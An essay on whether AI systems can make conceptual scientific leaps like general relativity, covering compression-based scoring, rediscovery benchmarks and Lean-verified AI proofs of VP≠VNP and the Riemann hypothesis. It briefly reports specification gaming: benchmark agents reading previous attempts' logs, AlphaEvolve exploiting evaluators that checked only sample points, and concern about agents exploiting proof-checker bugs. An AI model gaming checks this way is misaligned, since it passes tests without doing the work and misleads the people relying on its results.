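where g is the strength of gravity at that place. If the two masses are always equal, everything falls at the same rate. Newton confirmed this with pendulums to about one part in a thousand, and the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös later confirmed it to one part in a billion. Newton's theory allows the two masses to be equal but gives no reason why they should be.

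The one known anomaly was in the orbit of Mercury. The point where the planet comes closest to the sun shifts by 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts. At that rate, the extra shift would take over 4,000 years to equal the apparent width of the Moon. Irregularities in the orbit of Uranus had led astronomers to Neptune in 1846, so many attributed Mercury's extra shift to another unseen planet, close to the sun, which they named Vulcan.

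### Almost no error to reduce

Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses this history in *LLMs can't jump* to argue that a large language model (LLM) could not have invented general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory that matter and energy curve space and time. He points out that machine-learning systems improve by reducing a loss, which measures how far their predictions are from the data. The loss for Newton's theory was close to zero, so such a system would have had no incentive to develop a new account of space and time. It might well have tried to explain the small error in Mercury's predicted orbit by adding a planet, as astronomers did.

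Zahavy sets this out with a scheme from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, which relates a rule (rain wets the street), a case (it rained last night) and a result (the street is wet). Deduction goes from the rule and the case to the result. Induction goes from many cases and results to the rule. Abduction starts from a surprising result and proposes a case, or a new rule, that would explain it. Zahavy thinks language models are good at induction and are quickly mastering deduction. He accepts that a current model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but denies that it could have come up with them.

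The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains that Zahavy distinguishes two grades of abduction. The ordinary kind, which models can also do, is what a doctor does when matching symptoms to a known disease. The harder kind, "manipulative abduction", invents a cause that nobody yet has words for. Zahavy's example is what Einstein called the happiest thought of his life, that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. Einstein also imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. When the physicist lets go of objects, the floor rises to meet them all at once, so they seem to fall at the same rate whatever they are made of. If gravity and acceleration are the same thing locally (the equivalence principle), the equality of inertial and gravitational mass is no longer a coincidence.

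Zahavy's point about the loss is convincing for any system that judges theories by accuracy alone. Newton's theory matched the equality of inertial and gravitational mass exactly, but only by assuming it. Einstein thought the equality needed an explanation, and an accuracy score doesn't measure whether a theory explains what it gets right.

Einstein also had a more ordinary reason to look for a new theory. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, but under Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity no influence can travel faster than light. Zahavy thinks an AI system could plausibly find this conflict in the literature, much as a program finds a bug in code. This concession weakens his argument more than he acknowledges. Consistency with other accepted theories is one of Kuhn's five values, so a search scored on consistency as well as accuracy would have had a large error to reduce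 in 1907. But that score would not have been enough to choose between possible repairs, since the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström removed the same contradiction in 1912 and 1913 with a theory that left space and time uncurved.

Special relativity had already tied with a rival theory on accuracy. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether that the wave theory of light required. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts how Hendrik Lorentz saved the ether by proposing that objects moving through it shorten in the direction of travel, which cancels the expected signal. His mature theory used the same equations as Einstein's, so such experiments could not distinguish the two. It even included the altered time variable, which Henri Poincaré called "fictitious" and Einstein took to be simply time. Only Einstein's version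 led to general relativity. A program could eventually have distinguished the two theories, but only by keeping both, with equal scores, for about ten years.

### A patched theory and a unified one, in bits

A fixed standard might still handle these cases if it rewards something more general than accuracy. The best-known candidate comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who argued in 2008 that scientific discovery is a form of data compression. A learner that finds a regularity can store its observations in fewer bits (a bit is one yes-or-no choice). Schmidhuber's reward is the saving from each improvement:

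compression progress = bits needed with the old model − bits needed with the new model

Both terms refer to the same observations. The learner earns nothing from pure noise or from data it already understands completely, because neither gets any shorter.

A related rule for choosing between finished theories is minimum description length. It prefers the theory with the smallest total of

bits to state the theory + bits to state how the data depart from it

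The first term penalises complicated theories and the second penalises inaccurate ones, so the designer doesn't have to choose a separate weight for simplicity.

Suppose Newton's law takes 200 bits to write down and general relativity takes 410. A physicist using Newton's law must also state that inertial and gravitational mass are equal to one part in a billion, which takes about 30 bits, since 2³⁰ is roughly a billion. Describing Vulcan takes seven numbers of ten bits each, one for its mass and six for its orbit and position. The bit counts for the two laws and the leftover errors are invented.

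| | Newton's theory with patches | General relativity |
|---|---|---|
| The law | 200 | 410 |
| Equality of the two masses | 30 | 0 |
| Vulcan | 70 | 0 |
| Remaining errors | 50 | 50 |
| Total in 1915 | 350 | 460 |
| Three further effects, one patch each | 120 | 0 |
| Total afterwards | 470 | 460 |

In 1915 the patched theory wins by 110 bits, so a learner that switched to general relativity would have made negative progress. General relativity moves ahead only after physicists measure three more effects that each require a 40-bit patch to Newton's theory. These could be the bending of starlight near the sun, the slowing of clocks by gravity and the delay of radar signals that pass the sun. Eddington's expedition measured the first in 1919, but physicists did not measure the other two well until about the 1960s.

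Zahavy makes a similar objection to compression. He grants that Einstein might have been compressing hypotheses rather than data, by bringing inertia and gravity under one idea, but replies that "logical simplicity is often a retrospective property". General relativity looks elegant now that it is finished, but on the way there Einstein abandoned equations and went through a theory that was worse than both the one he started from and the one he ended with.

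That theory was the *Entwurf* (German for "sketch") of 1913, which Einstein wrote with his friend, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. It had ten complicated equations with no clear geometrical meaning, and it failed to explain Mercury's orbit. If it takes 600 bits to describe, Einstein went from a theory of 350 bits to one of 600 and then to one of 460, and a search that only accepts shorter descriptions would have stopped at 350. This is the same kind of deception as in the robot mazes, and a search could get round it by keeping some longer theories as candidates.

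Einstein and Grossmann also rejected a quantity nearly identical to the one in the final theory, which Grossmann had derived from the Riemann tensor, the correct mathematical measure of curvature. Any new theory had to agree with Newton's where gravity is weak and unchanging, and they concluded that a theory using this quantity did not. The test was reasonable, but they had made a wrong assumption about what a weak, unchanging field looks like in the new theory, and Einstein took two more years to discover the mistake. People can therefore miss a discovery even with a suitable test if they apply it incorrectly.

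Compression has a further weakness, because the length of a theory depends on the language. The 30 bits for the equality of the two masses disappear if a physicist writes the same letter *m* for both, as textbooks do. The coincidence that mattered so much to Einstein then costs nothing, and general relativity needs a fourth new effect before it wins. Conversely, its central equation takes up half a line:

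Rᵢₖ − ½gᵢₖR = −κTᵢₖ

The left side of Einstein's field equation describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy in them. The equation is short only for a reader who already knows the mathematics behind its symbols, which Einstein had to learn with Grossmann's help.

This worry has a standard mathematical answer. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest descriptions of the same data differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the languages. With enough data, the choice of language stops mattering. In 1915, though, the evidence that distinguished the two theories amounted to perhaps a few hundred bits, and the translator could easily be longer. Anyone who chose a language in which curved geometry had a short description would already have been well on the way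 to the theory.

A rule based on description length would therefore probably have favoured general relativity once enough evidence was available, without any change to the rule. But it would have been little help in finding the theory and unreliable for evaluating it when Einstein finished it.

### Whether the jump needs a body

Zahavy believes that Einstein reached the equivalence principle by imagining the bodily sensation of a falling man, and that a system trained only on text cannot do this. He therefore proposes giving AI systems "world models", simulated environments in which they could, for instance, cut a lift's cable and see what happens.

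Most of the replies in 2026 attacked this part of the argument. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, use the case of Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed amounts, E = hν, where ν is the frequency of the radiation and h is a constant. They describe this as a response to a mathematical disaster. Classical physics implied that a hot body should give off more and more energy at higher frequencies, which adds up to infinity. Planck did not rely on sensation to make this step, which he later called "an act of desperation".

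Historians usually say instead that Planck had already fitted a formula to new measurements and was looking for a way to derive it, and that physicists began to speak of an "ultraviolet catastrophe" only about a decade later. Both versions support the point about bodies, since Planck was working with equations in each, but they don't help much with Zahavy's point about the loss. Planck had measurements that the older formulas did not fit, whereas the corresponding measurements in Einstein's case agreed with Newton.

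Balani and Panda suggest that language models lack a physical penalty for being wrong. They think a system will give up a basic rule only if it suffers such a penalty for holding on to an error, whereas a language model uses the same energy on a wrong answer as on a right one. They cite an experiment in which a Llama model with 70 billion parameters correctly answered every question about established results, but only 17 per cent of those that required extrapolation. The spread of its predictions, a measure of its uncertainty, hardly changed. This is fair evidence that a model may give no sign that a question is beyond its ability, but they have not tested whether a physical penalty would help. The proposal also fits Einstein's own motive badly, since the equality of inertial and gravitational mass imposed no physical penalty on anyone.

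In another reply, a blog post that Balani and Panda summarise, Yong Zheng-Xin notes that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations mostly by deduction. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory and assumed that a particular kind of particle carries gravity. Einstein's thought experiment about a falling man was therefore not the only way to reach them. However, quantum field theory did not exist in 1915, and Feynman knew which equations he was hoping to reach.

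Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, makes the narrower claim that at least one kind of abduction needs no body. This kind, "identity abduction", means proposing that two structures from different fields are the same object and stating exactly which part of one corresponds to which part of the other. In Farmer's example, a model suggested that the mathematics in a diagram from the theory of gravitational waves was equivalent to a method astronomers use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies, and then verified the match. Farmer presents this as a single case showing that identity abduction without a body is possible, and proposes a benchmark to measure how often it happens.

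An identity of this sort can be checked by deduction as soon as somebody states it, because one mismatch refutes it. The test for such a discovery therefore already exists. Balani and Panda suggest that the equivalence principle may be another example, since it equates two kinds of mass. But experiments had shown before Einstein's proposal that the two masses agree very closely, so checking that agreement could not have shown that his idea improved on Newton's theory.

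### A puzzle with the obvious answer ruled out

Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tried to make part of the dispute measurable. In their puzzles, a model has to fill the gap in incomplete tables. In the simplest puzzle, a single starting item leads through an unknown middle set to a single final item, and the natural guess is that the middle set has one item too.

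The researchers then require an operation on the middle set that moves at least one item, returns every item to its place when applied twice, and leaves alone the item that the starting item leads to. The set may have at most three members. The only solution is a set of three in which one item stays put and the other two swap places. The model has to drop the obvious answer and invent two items that appear nowhere in the tables.

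Fourteen models attempted 259 such puzzles, and in 13,300 answers under the added conditions they gave the obvious completion only once. On one family of puzzles, three of the models gave the obvious answer in 106 of 108 trials without the conditions and the correct new one in 159 of 162 trials with them. These results count against the claim that language models cannot abandon a default. But Shi and colleagues point out that they supplied both the conditions and the form of the answer. Einstein had to decide for himself what conditions a theory of gravity should meet, and several physicists of his time would have chosen different ones.

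### Training a model on old books

A more direct approach is to give a machine what scientists knew before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery itself. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested this for general relativity at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He proposed training a model on human knowledge up to 1911 as a test of general AI, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*.

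The training cut-off makes a big difference to what the test measures. Einstein had the falling-man idea in 1907 and published the equivalence principle in a review article soon afterwards, so a complete library from 1911 would contain it. A model trained on that library would have to find the mathematics and complete the theory. This would be very impressive, but Zahavy already thinks a machine could do most of it. To test the jump he describes, the cut-off has to come before 1907.

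Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a language model called Machina Mirabilis only on text from before 1900, hoping that it would produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. His prompts described physical effects that people could already observe, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea of light quanta, but it did not develop the thought. *Science and Technology Daily* reports that the model failed most of the time and usually imitated the phrasing of old texts without understanding how the effects were related.

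For general relativity, Hla also gave the model the thought experiment about the lift. This is the step that Zahavy thinks machines cannot take, so a success would have been little evidence that the model could take it alone. The failures are also hard to interpret, because much less text survives from before 1900 than current models are trained on, and a model trained on it may simply be weak at physics. To rule this out, someone would have to show that the same model can solve ordinary physics problems of its own period.

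The independent computer scientist Nick Levine and his colleagues trained a model called Talkie on text from before 1930, planning to test whether it could predict later science. They had trouble enforcing the cut-off, because some historical documents are misdated and digitising them introduces more errors. Talkie could sometimes correctly answer questions about the 1950s. Even one leaked sentence might make a model appear to have discovered something that was in its training data.

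Researchers can avoid the problem by inventing the physics. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tests how current models reason in worlds with different laws, such as one where force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration. The British research agency ARIA (2026) built the Albert Benchmark, in which AI agents must work out the rules of hidden simulated worlds. Agents in early runs could sometimes see old logs or shared folders, and some engaged in ordinary specification gaming by trying to read previous attempts instead of investigating the world.

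### Accurate orbits and wrong laws

Keyon Vafa and his colleagues at MIT and Harvard asked in 2025 whether a model that predicts well has found the law behind what it predicts. They trained a model on the orbits of many simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law of gravity, and then examined what law the model was using. It used different laws for different systems, and all of them were wrong.

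A model can do this because an orbit is so regular. Someone who has watched a planet complete one orbit can predict the next fairly well by copying the first, without knowing the sun's mass or how its gravity weakens with distance. But the copied path will not help predict the tides or the path of a spacecraft on a different course. Newton's law covers all of these, which is why physicists value it more than a set of accurate tables.

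In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the team asked whether models had moved from prediction to a world model so far, not whether they ever could. His colleague Sendhil Mullainathan adds that people know how to measure how well a model predicts but still need "a way to test for whether it has understood well". According to *Science and Technology Daily*, Mullainathan also thinks evaluations of AI systems should consider a theory's simplicity and scope as well as its accuracy.

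The team could tell that the model's laws were wrong because they had written Newton's law into the simulation. They therefore knew that accurate prediction was a proxy for finding the law. An astronomer before Newton, given the same model, would have seen very good predictions and a confusing set of formulas. She might reasonably have concluded that each planetary system has its own law.

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, believe that AI research as a whole is moving away from theories like Newton's. Physicists began by predicting patterns, went on to laws such as Kepler's, and arrived at theories built on general principles. In AI, early work often searched for explicit equations, while recent successes such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and GraphCast, which forecasts the weather, are accurate but don't provide a clear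 theoretical understanding. Shalyt and colleagues think the missing skill is posing the right questions or inventing the principles that guide a new theory. Consistent with their view, the shift may have happened because developers build what they can score, and a forecast is much easier to score than a principle.

### Examiners who already know the answer

The Einstein Test is the most detailed published plan for a rediscovery test. A committee of experts secretly chooses a historical breakthrough and assembles the knowledge that came before it. The AI system trains on that material and receives an open problem of the period, worded so that it does not point to the solution. The system may request experiments, and a second group of experts supplies any results that people at the time could have obtained. Once the system submits its final answer, the examiners compare it with the historical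 one. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent or better.

Such a test would measure whether a machine can generate the idea, but not whether anyone could have recognised it at the time, because the examiners know from later science what to look for. For example, a reader who knows about light quanta immediately notices the remark about separate pulses in the output of Hla's model. In 1900, when nearly all physicists regarded light as a wave, the remark would have looked like another of the model's mistakes.

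Repeated attempts widen the gap. If a model answers 200 times and one answer contains the right idea, an examiner with the solution can find that answer and pass the model, but a scientist without the solution needs some other reason to spend years on it. ARIA runs each model three times in each of its worlds and reports the best run. This is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but only someone who can already score the answers can tell which run was best.

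A test of recognition would need a different design. Examiners could train a model on text up to 1913, show it several theories of gravity without saying where they came from, and ask which deserved more work and why. The theories could be Newton's with Vulcan added, Nordström's, the *Entwurf*, and Einstein's final equations. Nordström's would be a serious competitor, since it agreed with special relativity and was much simpler than Einstein's. If the model chose Einstein's because that theory accounted for Mercury's orbit, it would be using a standard that astronomers already accepted.

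On 18 November 1915 Einstein announced that his new equations gave the correct motion for Mercury, a week before he presented them in final form. In 1919 Eddington found that the sun bends starlight by about the amount the theory predicts. Scientists already judged theories by their accuracy and by whether their new predictions succeeded, so they could use existing standards to evaluate the finished theory.

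During the eight years before that, Einstein had far less evidence. The equivalence principle implied that gravity bends light, but nobody had yet measured the effect, and the *Entwurf* got Mercury's orbit wrong. He kept going largely because he was convinced that the laws of physics should take the same form for every observer, however that observer moves. Few of his colleagues demanded this of a theory of gravity, and a search procedure that used their standards might well have dropped the project in 1913.

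The Einstein Test also calls for a forward-looking version, in which a system receives everything known today and has to produce a new breakthrough. That version has no historical answer to compare with. The examiners would have to judge the result by present standards or wait for evidence like Eddington's, and in the meantime somebody would have to decide which of the system's theories were worth the cost of an expedition.

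## Mathematics with a fixed proof checker

A mathematical proof doesn't have to be tested against observations, as Einstein's prediction about starlight was during an eclipse. A computer can now check a proof step by step, using rules that stay the same whatever the proof is about. This makes mathematics the best case for thinking that a fixed evaluation function can be enough. In November 2026, AI systems working with such a checker proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, and settled a central question of computer science that dated from the 1970s.

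### What Lean checks

The checker in both cases was Lean, a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematics as code. As Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), a formal proof is worked out from the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, which usually takes too many steps to check by hand. People writing proofs can save work by citing Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

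The code for a theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) starts with the statement that 2 = 2. An author who has no proof yet can type "sorry" in its place, and Lean will show nothing left to prove. This also works for false statements, so anyone relying on a Lean proof has to check that it contains no "sorry".

Lean can check that a proof establishes its statement, but a person has to decide whether the statement means what it should. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes a version in Lean that looks right but allows a, b and c to be zero. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will reject any proof of it, but won't warn that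 the author meant something else.

Long definitions make such mistakes harder to find. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a mistake in a definition would probably have made the statement false.

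Some Lean code proves less than a reader might assume. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did. A formal proof can also differ from the written proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a finding that the two differ for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In such a case, the theorem may be true and the Lean proof correct even though the written proof contains a mistake.

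The checker itself may have faults. Every Lean proof must pass a small program called the kernel, and people using AI found several bugs in it in 2026. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls worries that an AI agent would exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof, though he has never seen an agent do this unless asked to. He wrote another checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is sound.

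In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman objects that believing a result because Lean has verified it is basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't consider a theorem known to him until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. By this standard, mathematicians also appeal to authority whenever they cite a theorem whose proof they haven't read, as they often do. With Lean, other people can at least check the verification using independent software.

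### A search scored by size

Lean gives the same final verdict to a proof that fails in its last line as to random typing. It recognises a correct proof very well but gives the search for one little guidance. FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, instead work on problems where a score can improve gradually.

FunSearch's best-known result, published in 2023, concerns cap sets. Each point has a fixed number of coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2. Three points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of points that contains no line, and mathematicians want to know how large one can be. With four coordinates, this is the card game Set, in which players can lay out at most 20 of the 81 cards without a matching three. With eight coordinates, there are 6,561 points, far too many for a computer to try every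 collection.

The search works like this:

1. The researchers write a short program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a line. They leave out the function that sets the priorities.
2. FunSearch takes a few high-scoring versions of that function from its store and gives them to a language model, which writes a new version.
3. An evaluator runs the program with the new function and counts the points in the resulting cap set. It discards functions that crash or take too long.
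4. FunSearch stores the new function with its score and returns to step 2.

It also keeps several separate populations of functions, so that an early success does not crowd out everything else. In eight dimensions, the search found a cap set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496.

While working on a related construction, the researchers read one of the programs and noticed that it treated its coordinates in groups of three and that rotating the coordinates within a group did not change the result. The score did not measure symmetry. They restricted the search to constructions with this symmetry and found larger ones, which raised the known lower limit on how fast cap sets grow with each added dimension from 2.2180 to 2.2202. The evaluator detected both improvements, but a person's observation guided the search to the second.

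AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, applies the same loop to longer programs. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four complex matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49. Later that year, Terence Tao and three colleagues tried it on 67 mathematical problems and found that it sometimes exploited evaluators that checked too little. In some problems a function had to be positive everywhere, but the evaluator tested it only at sample points, so the search could find functions that dipped below zero in between. For example, x² − x is never negative at a whole number, but it equals −0.25 when x is 0.5. This is ordinary specification gaming, and an evaluator that proves the condition for every value removes the loophole.

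In searches of this kind, the researchers have already named the type of object they want. Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, points out that AlphaEvolve and FunSearch have mostly produced better constructions and bounds, and contrasts them with Évariste Galois's work on equations. Niels Abel had shown in 1824 that no general formula using ordinary arithmetic and roots solves every equation of the fifth degree. Some of these equations can still be solved that way, and Galois explained which ones by associating each equation with a group of rearrangements of its solutions. A longer list of examples would not have explained this. The study of groups became a field of its own.

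### VP ≠ VNP and two short sums

In May 2026, AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. The November results were about much broader theories, and mathematicians have begun to describe the ideas in them.

Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November, both with Lean code. The theorem concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with a and b in its top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger grids have many more terms, but the two quantities still differ only in the signs of those terms. For a 100-by-100 grid, a computer can find the determinant in under a million multiplications, while the best known methods for the permanent need roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰.

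In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that additions and multiplications alone cannot give the permanent efficiently. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's model proved that an n-by-n permanent needs a number of operations that grows at least as fast as

2^(c(log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c. Any fixed power of n, such as n¹⁰, can be written as 2^(10 log n). If c is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, Anthropic's bound overtakes n² once n passes 256, but overtakes n¹⁰ only when n has about 300 digits. The bound eventually beats every power of n, as the theorem requires, though it remains far below 2ⁿ.

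Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes both proofs as a difficult kind of compression followed by diagonalisation, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". Diagonalisation constructs something that is not on a given list by making it differ from the first item in one place, from the second in another, and so on. Fortnow adds that Anthropic's proof divides the problem into two cases with a variant of Volker Strassen's "asymptotic spectrum" and uses diagonalisation for only one of them. Neither proof uses geometric complexity theory, a research programme that mathematicians had developed largely for this question. A committee funding work on the problem would have had to judge which approach was promising, but checking a proof in Lean did not require that judgement.

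*两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that Tom Gur, a computer scientist at Cambridge, judged that the result goes far beyond earlier techniques. He thought it provides powerful tools for studying how hard computations are, but that it remains to be seen how widely they apply.

### A proof of 17 million lines

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the important zeros of the zeta function all have real part ½. This conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, would mean that the error in the standard estimate of how many primes there are up to x never grows much faster than √x. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with the company's model Claude.

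*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps. The first, which is the hard one, puts an upper limit slightly above √x on certain weighted sums over the primes. The second uses calculus to show that a zero with a real part above ½ would eventually break this limit. For example, a zero at 0.7 would produce fluctuations of about x^0.7, which is ten million when x is ten billion, while √x is a hundred thousand. The third uses the fact that the zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line at ½, so if there are none to the right of the line, there are none to the left.

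The main new idea is in the hard step. Mathematicians could already prove a related statement in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Around 1969, Sergei Stepanov limited the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial that vanishes many times at each solution. If a polynomial of degree 100 vanishes ten times at every solution, there can be at most ten solutions. But vanishing many times involves derivatives, which whole numbers don't have. The new proof gets a similar effect from a chain of about √x theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another.

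The Lean community certified the proof the next day, and few proofs have been checked as thoroughly. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and several independent checkers accepted it. Two tools also confirmed that the theorem proved in the code exactly matches Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted beforehand.

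Explaining the proof has taken longer. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked that week's results by how far people had "digested" them and put this one last. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, wrote a 265-page guide with help from AI. He says in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) that the guide still relies on thirteen hypotheses it does not prove. In *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, Holtz (2026) gives a much shorter derivation but leaves out the proof of the key arithmetic bound. By early December, people could follow how the limit on the sums implies the hypothesis, but the only complete proof of the limit was in Lean.

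### Validity, worth and fruitfulness

Lean checks whether a proof is valid. It does not assess whether the question was worth asking or whether a new definition in the proof is fruitful, meaning that it leads to further mathematics. Lean would accept a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a proof of 2 = 2 alike, and a program could quickly generate a million true sums that the checker would also accept.

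The definition of entropy shows why fruitfulness is hard to score. In the 1950s mathematicians wanted to know when two endless random sequences are really the same process in a different code. Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai borrowed entropy from physics, where it measures disorder, and showed that two such processes can be the same only if their entropies are equal. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss and a fair four-sided die has two bits per throw, so their sequences are different processes. In 1970 Donald Ornstein proved the converse for independent trials. A five-sided die that shows one face half the time and each of the others an eighth of the time also has an entropy of

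½ × 1 + 4 × (⅛ × 3) = 2 bits

so there is a way to turn its sequences into those of the fair four-sided die and back again. Gangloff notes that Lewis Bowen extended the idea in 2010 to problems the original definition could not handle. Someone scoring the definition in 1960 would have had to guess at both of these later results.

Gangloff considers a program that proposes definitions and scores each by how many theorems follow from it. He accepts that this might work for judging candidates, but argues that somebody must first decide what kind of thing to look for, as Alan Turing did when he treated a clerk following rules as a mathematical object. This objection seems weaker for a program that writes in Lean, where it can define almost anything a mathematician can. Scoring the definitions looks harder. For example, the program could define a "blue" number as one that equals 7. Any number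 of theorems follow (a blue number plus 1 is 8, a blue number plus 2 is 9), so the definition would score extremely well and be useless. AM, a discovery program of the 1970s, had to rely on rules of thumb for what makes a concept interesting.

A search could instead reward definitions that shorten proofs of theorems people already value. That would exclude blue numbers, but also definitions useful mainly in subjects that do not exist yet. Definitions are also hard to replace once thousands of theorems depend on them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into code but expect a badly run one to do lasting damage.

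### Sixty-one years from Riemann to Einstein

For about two thousand years, mathematicians tried to derive Euclid's postulate about parallel lines from his other axioms. Around 1830, Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai independently published geometries in which the postulate is false. In an 1854 lecture, Riemann went further and described spaces of any number of dimensions whose curvature can vary from place to place. On the curved surface of a globe, for example, a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator can have three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees instead of the 180 in a flat triangle.

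Einstein used Riemann's geometry for his theory of gravity in 1915, 61 years after Riemann's 1854 lecture. A proof checker at the time of the lecture could have confirmed that Riemann's later theorems followed from his definitions, but it would also have accepted correct theorems about spaces nobody would ever need. If physicists had scored the geometry by its use in physics, it would have scored zero for six decades.

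The geometry survived because mathematicians valued it for other reasons. They used it to study surfaces, and by 1900 they had built a calculus for curved spaces, which Grossmann later showed Einstein. Riemann had already said in the lecture that experience would have to decide the true geometry of physical space, and physicists later judged his geometry by that standard. For most of those years they had no evidence favouring a curved space, and waiting helped only because mathematicians had kept working on the theory.

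### From four colours to videos

Mathematicians have argued before about a proof they could not read. Under the four colour theorem, any map can be coloured with at most four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and had a computer check each one, which took over a thousand hours.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that relying on a computer brought experiment into mathematics and changed what counts as a proof. Others, including the mathematician Paul Halmos, thought they learned very little from the proof. Georges Gonthier largely answered Tymoczko's objection in 2005 by verifying a complete proof with the proof checker Coq. He followed a simpler proof from the 1990s, which needs only 633 arrangements. This did little to answer Halmos's objection, because a reliable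 check of 633 cases still gives no simple reason why four colours are enough.

The same disagreement arose again over the Riemann hypothesis. The number theorist Brian Conrad called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, disagrees and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away. In his view, a proof once existed only if its author understood it, but proof and understanding are now clearly different. He tells students that understanding is the goal, and ends his post with "Now the work on RH can begin." Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

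A new proof used to be good evidence that its author understood the subject, so conferences and employers could encourage understanding by rewarding proofs. Because of AI, a proof is no longer good evidence of understanding, and STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is changing its rules in response. Its committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but each paper must come with a video in which an author explains the work, and nobody may submit more than five papers.

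Hiring raises the same question. Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that a group of theory faculty want committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. With these changes, people judge something that Lean cannot score. A video is only a proxy, since an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI system has written. Live questions would probably be harder to prepare for.

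### The judgement inside a famous problem

Someone who thinks a fixed checker is enough can reply that mathematicians have already judged famous problems to be important. They have wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, since 1859. A search that tries to prove it and checks the proofs with Lean therefore doesn't need to measure importance.

This reply is stronger than it may look, because anything that helps reach the target also becomes valuable. A lemma or definition is worth having if the final proof needs it. The system that worked on the Riemann hypothesis was not rewarded for originality, yet the proof contains a long chain of theta lifts that number theorists find new and surprising. A fixed test at the end of a hard problem can make it necessary to invent things that are not part of the test.

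However, the test will not identify those inventions. Rubinstein reports that the final theorems depend on 1,484,729 separate declarations in Lean. The checker treats them all alike, so number theorists have to work out which few contain ideas they could use elsewhere. All of them remain in the proof, so people can come back to it with new questions, but a valuable idea from one of the failed attempts would be harder to recover.

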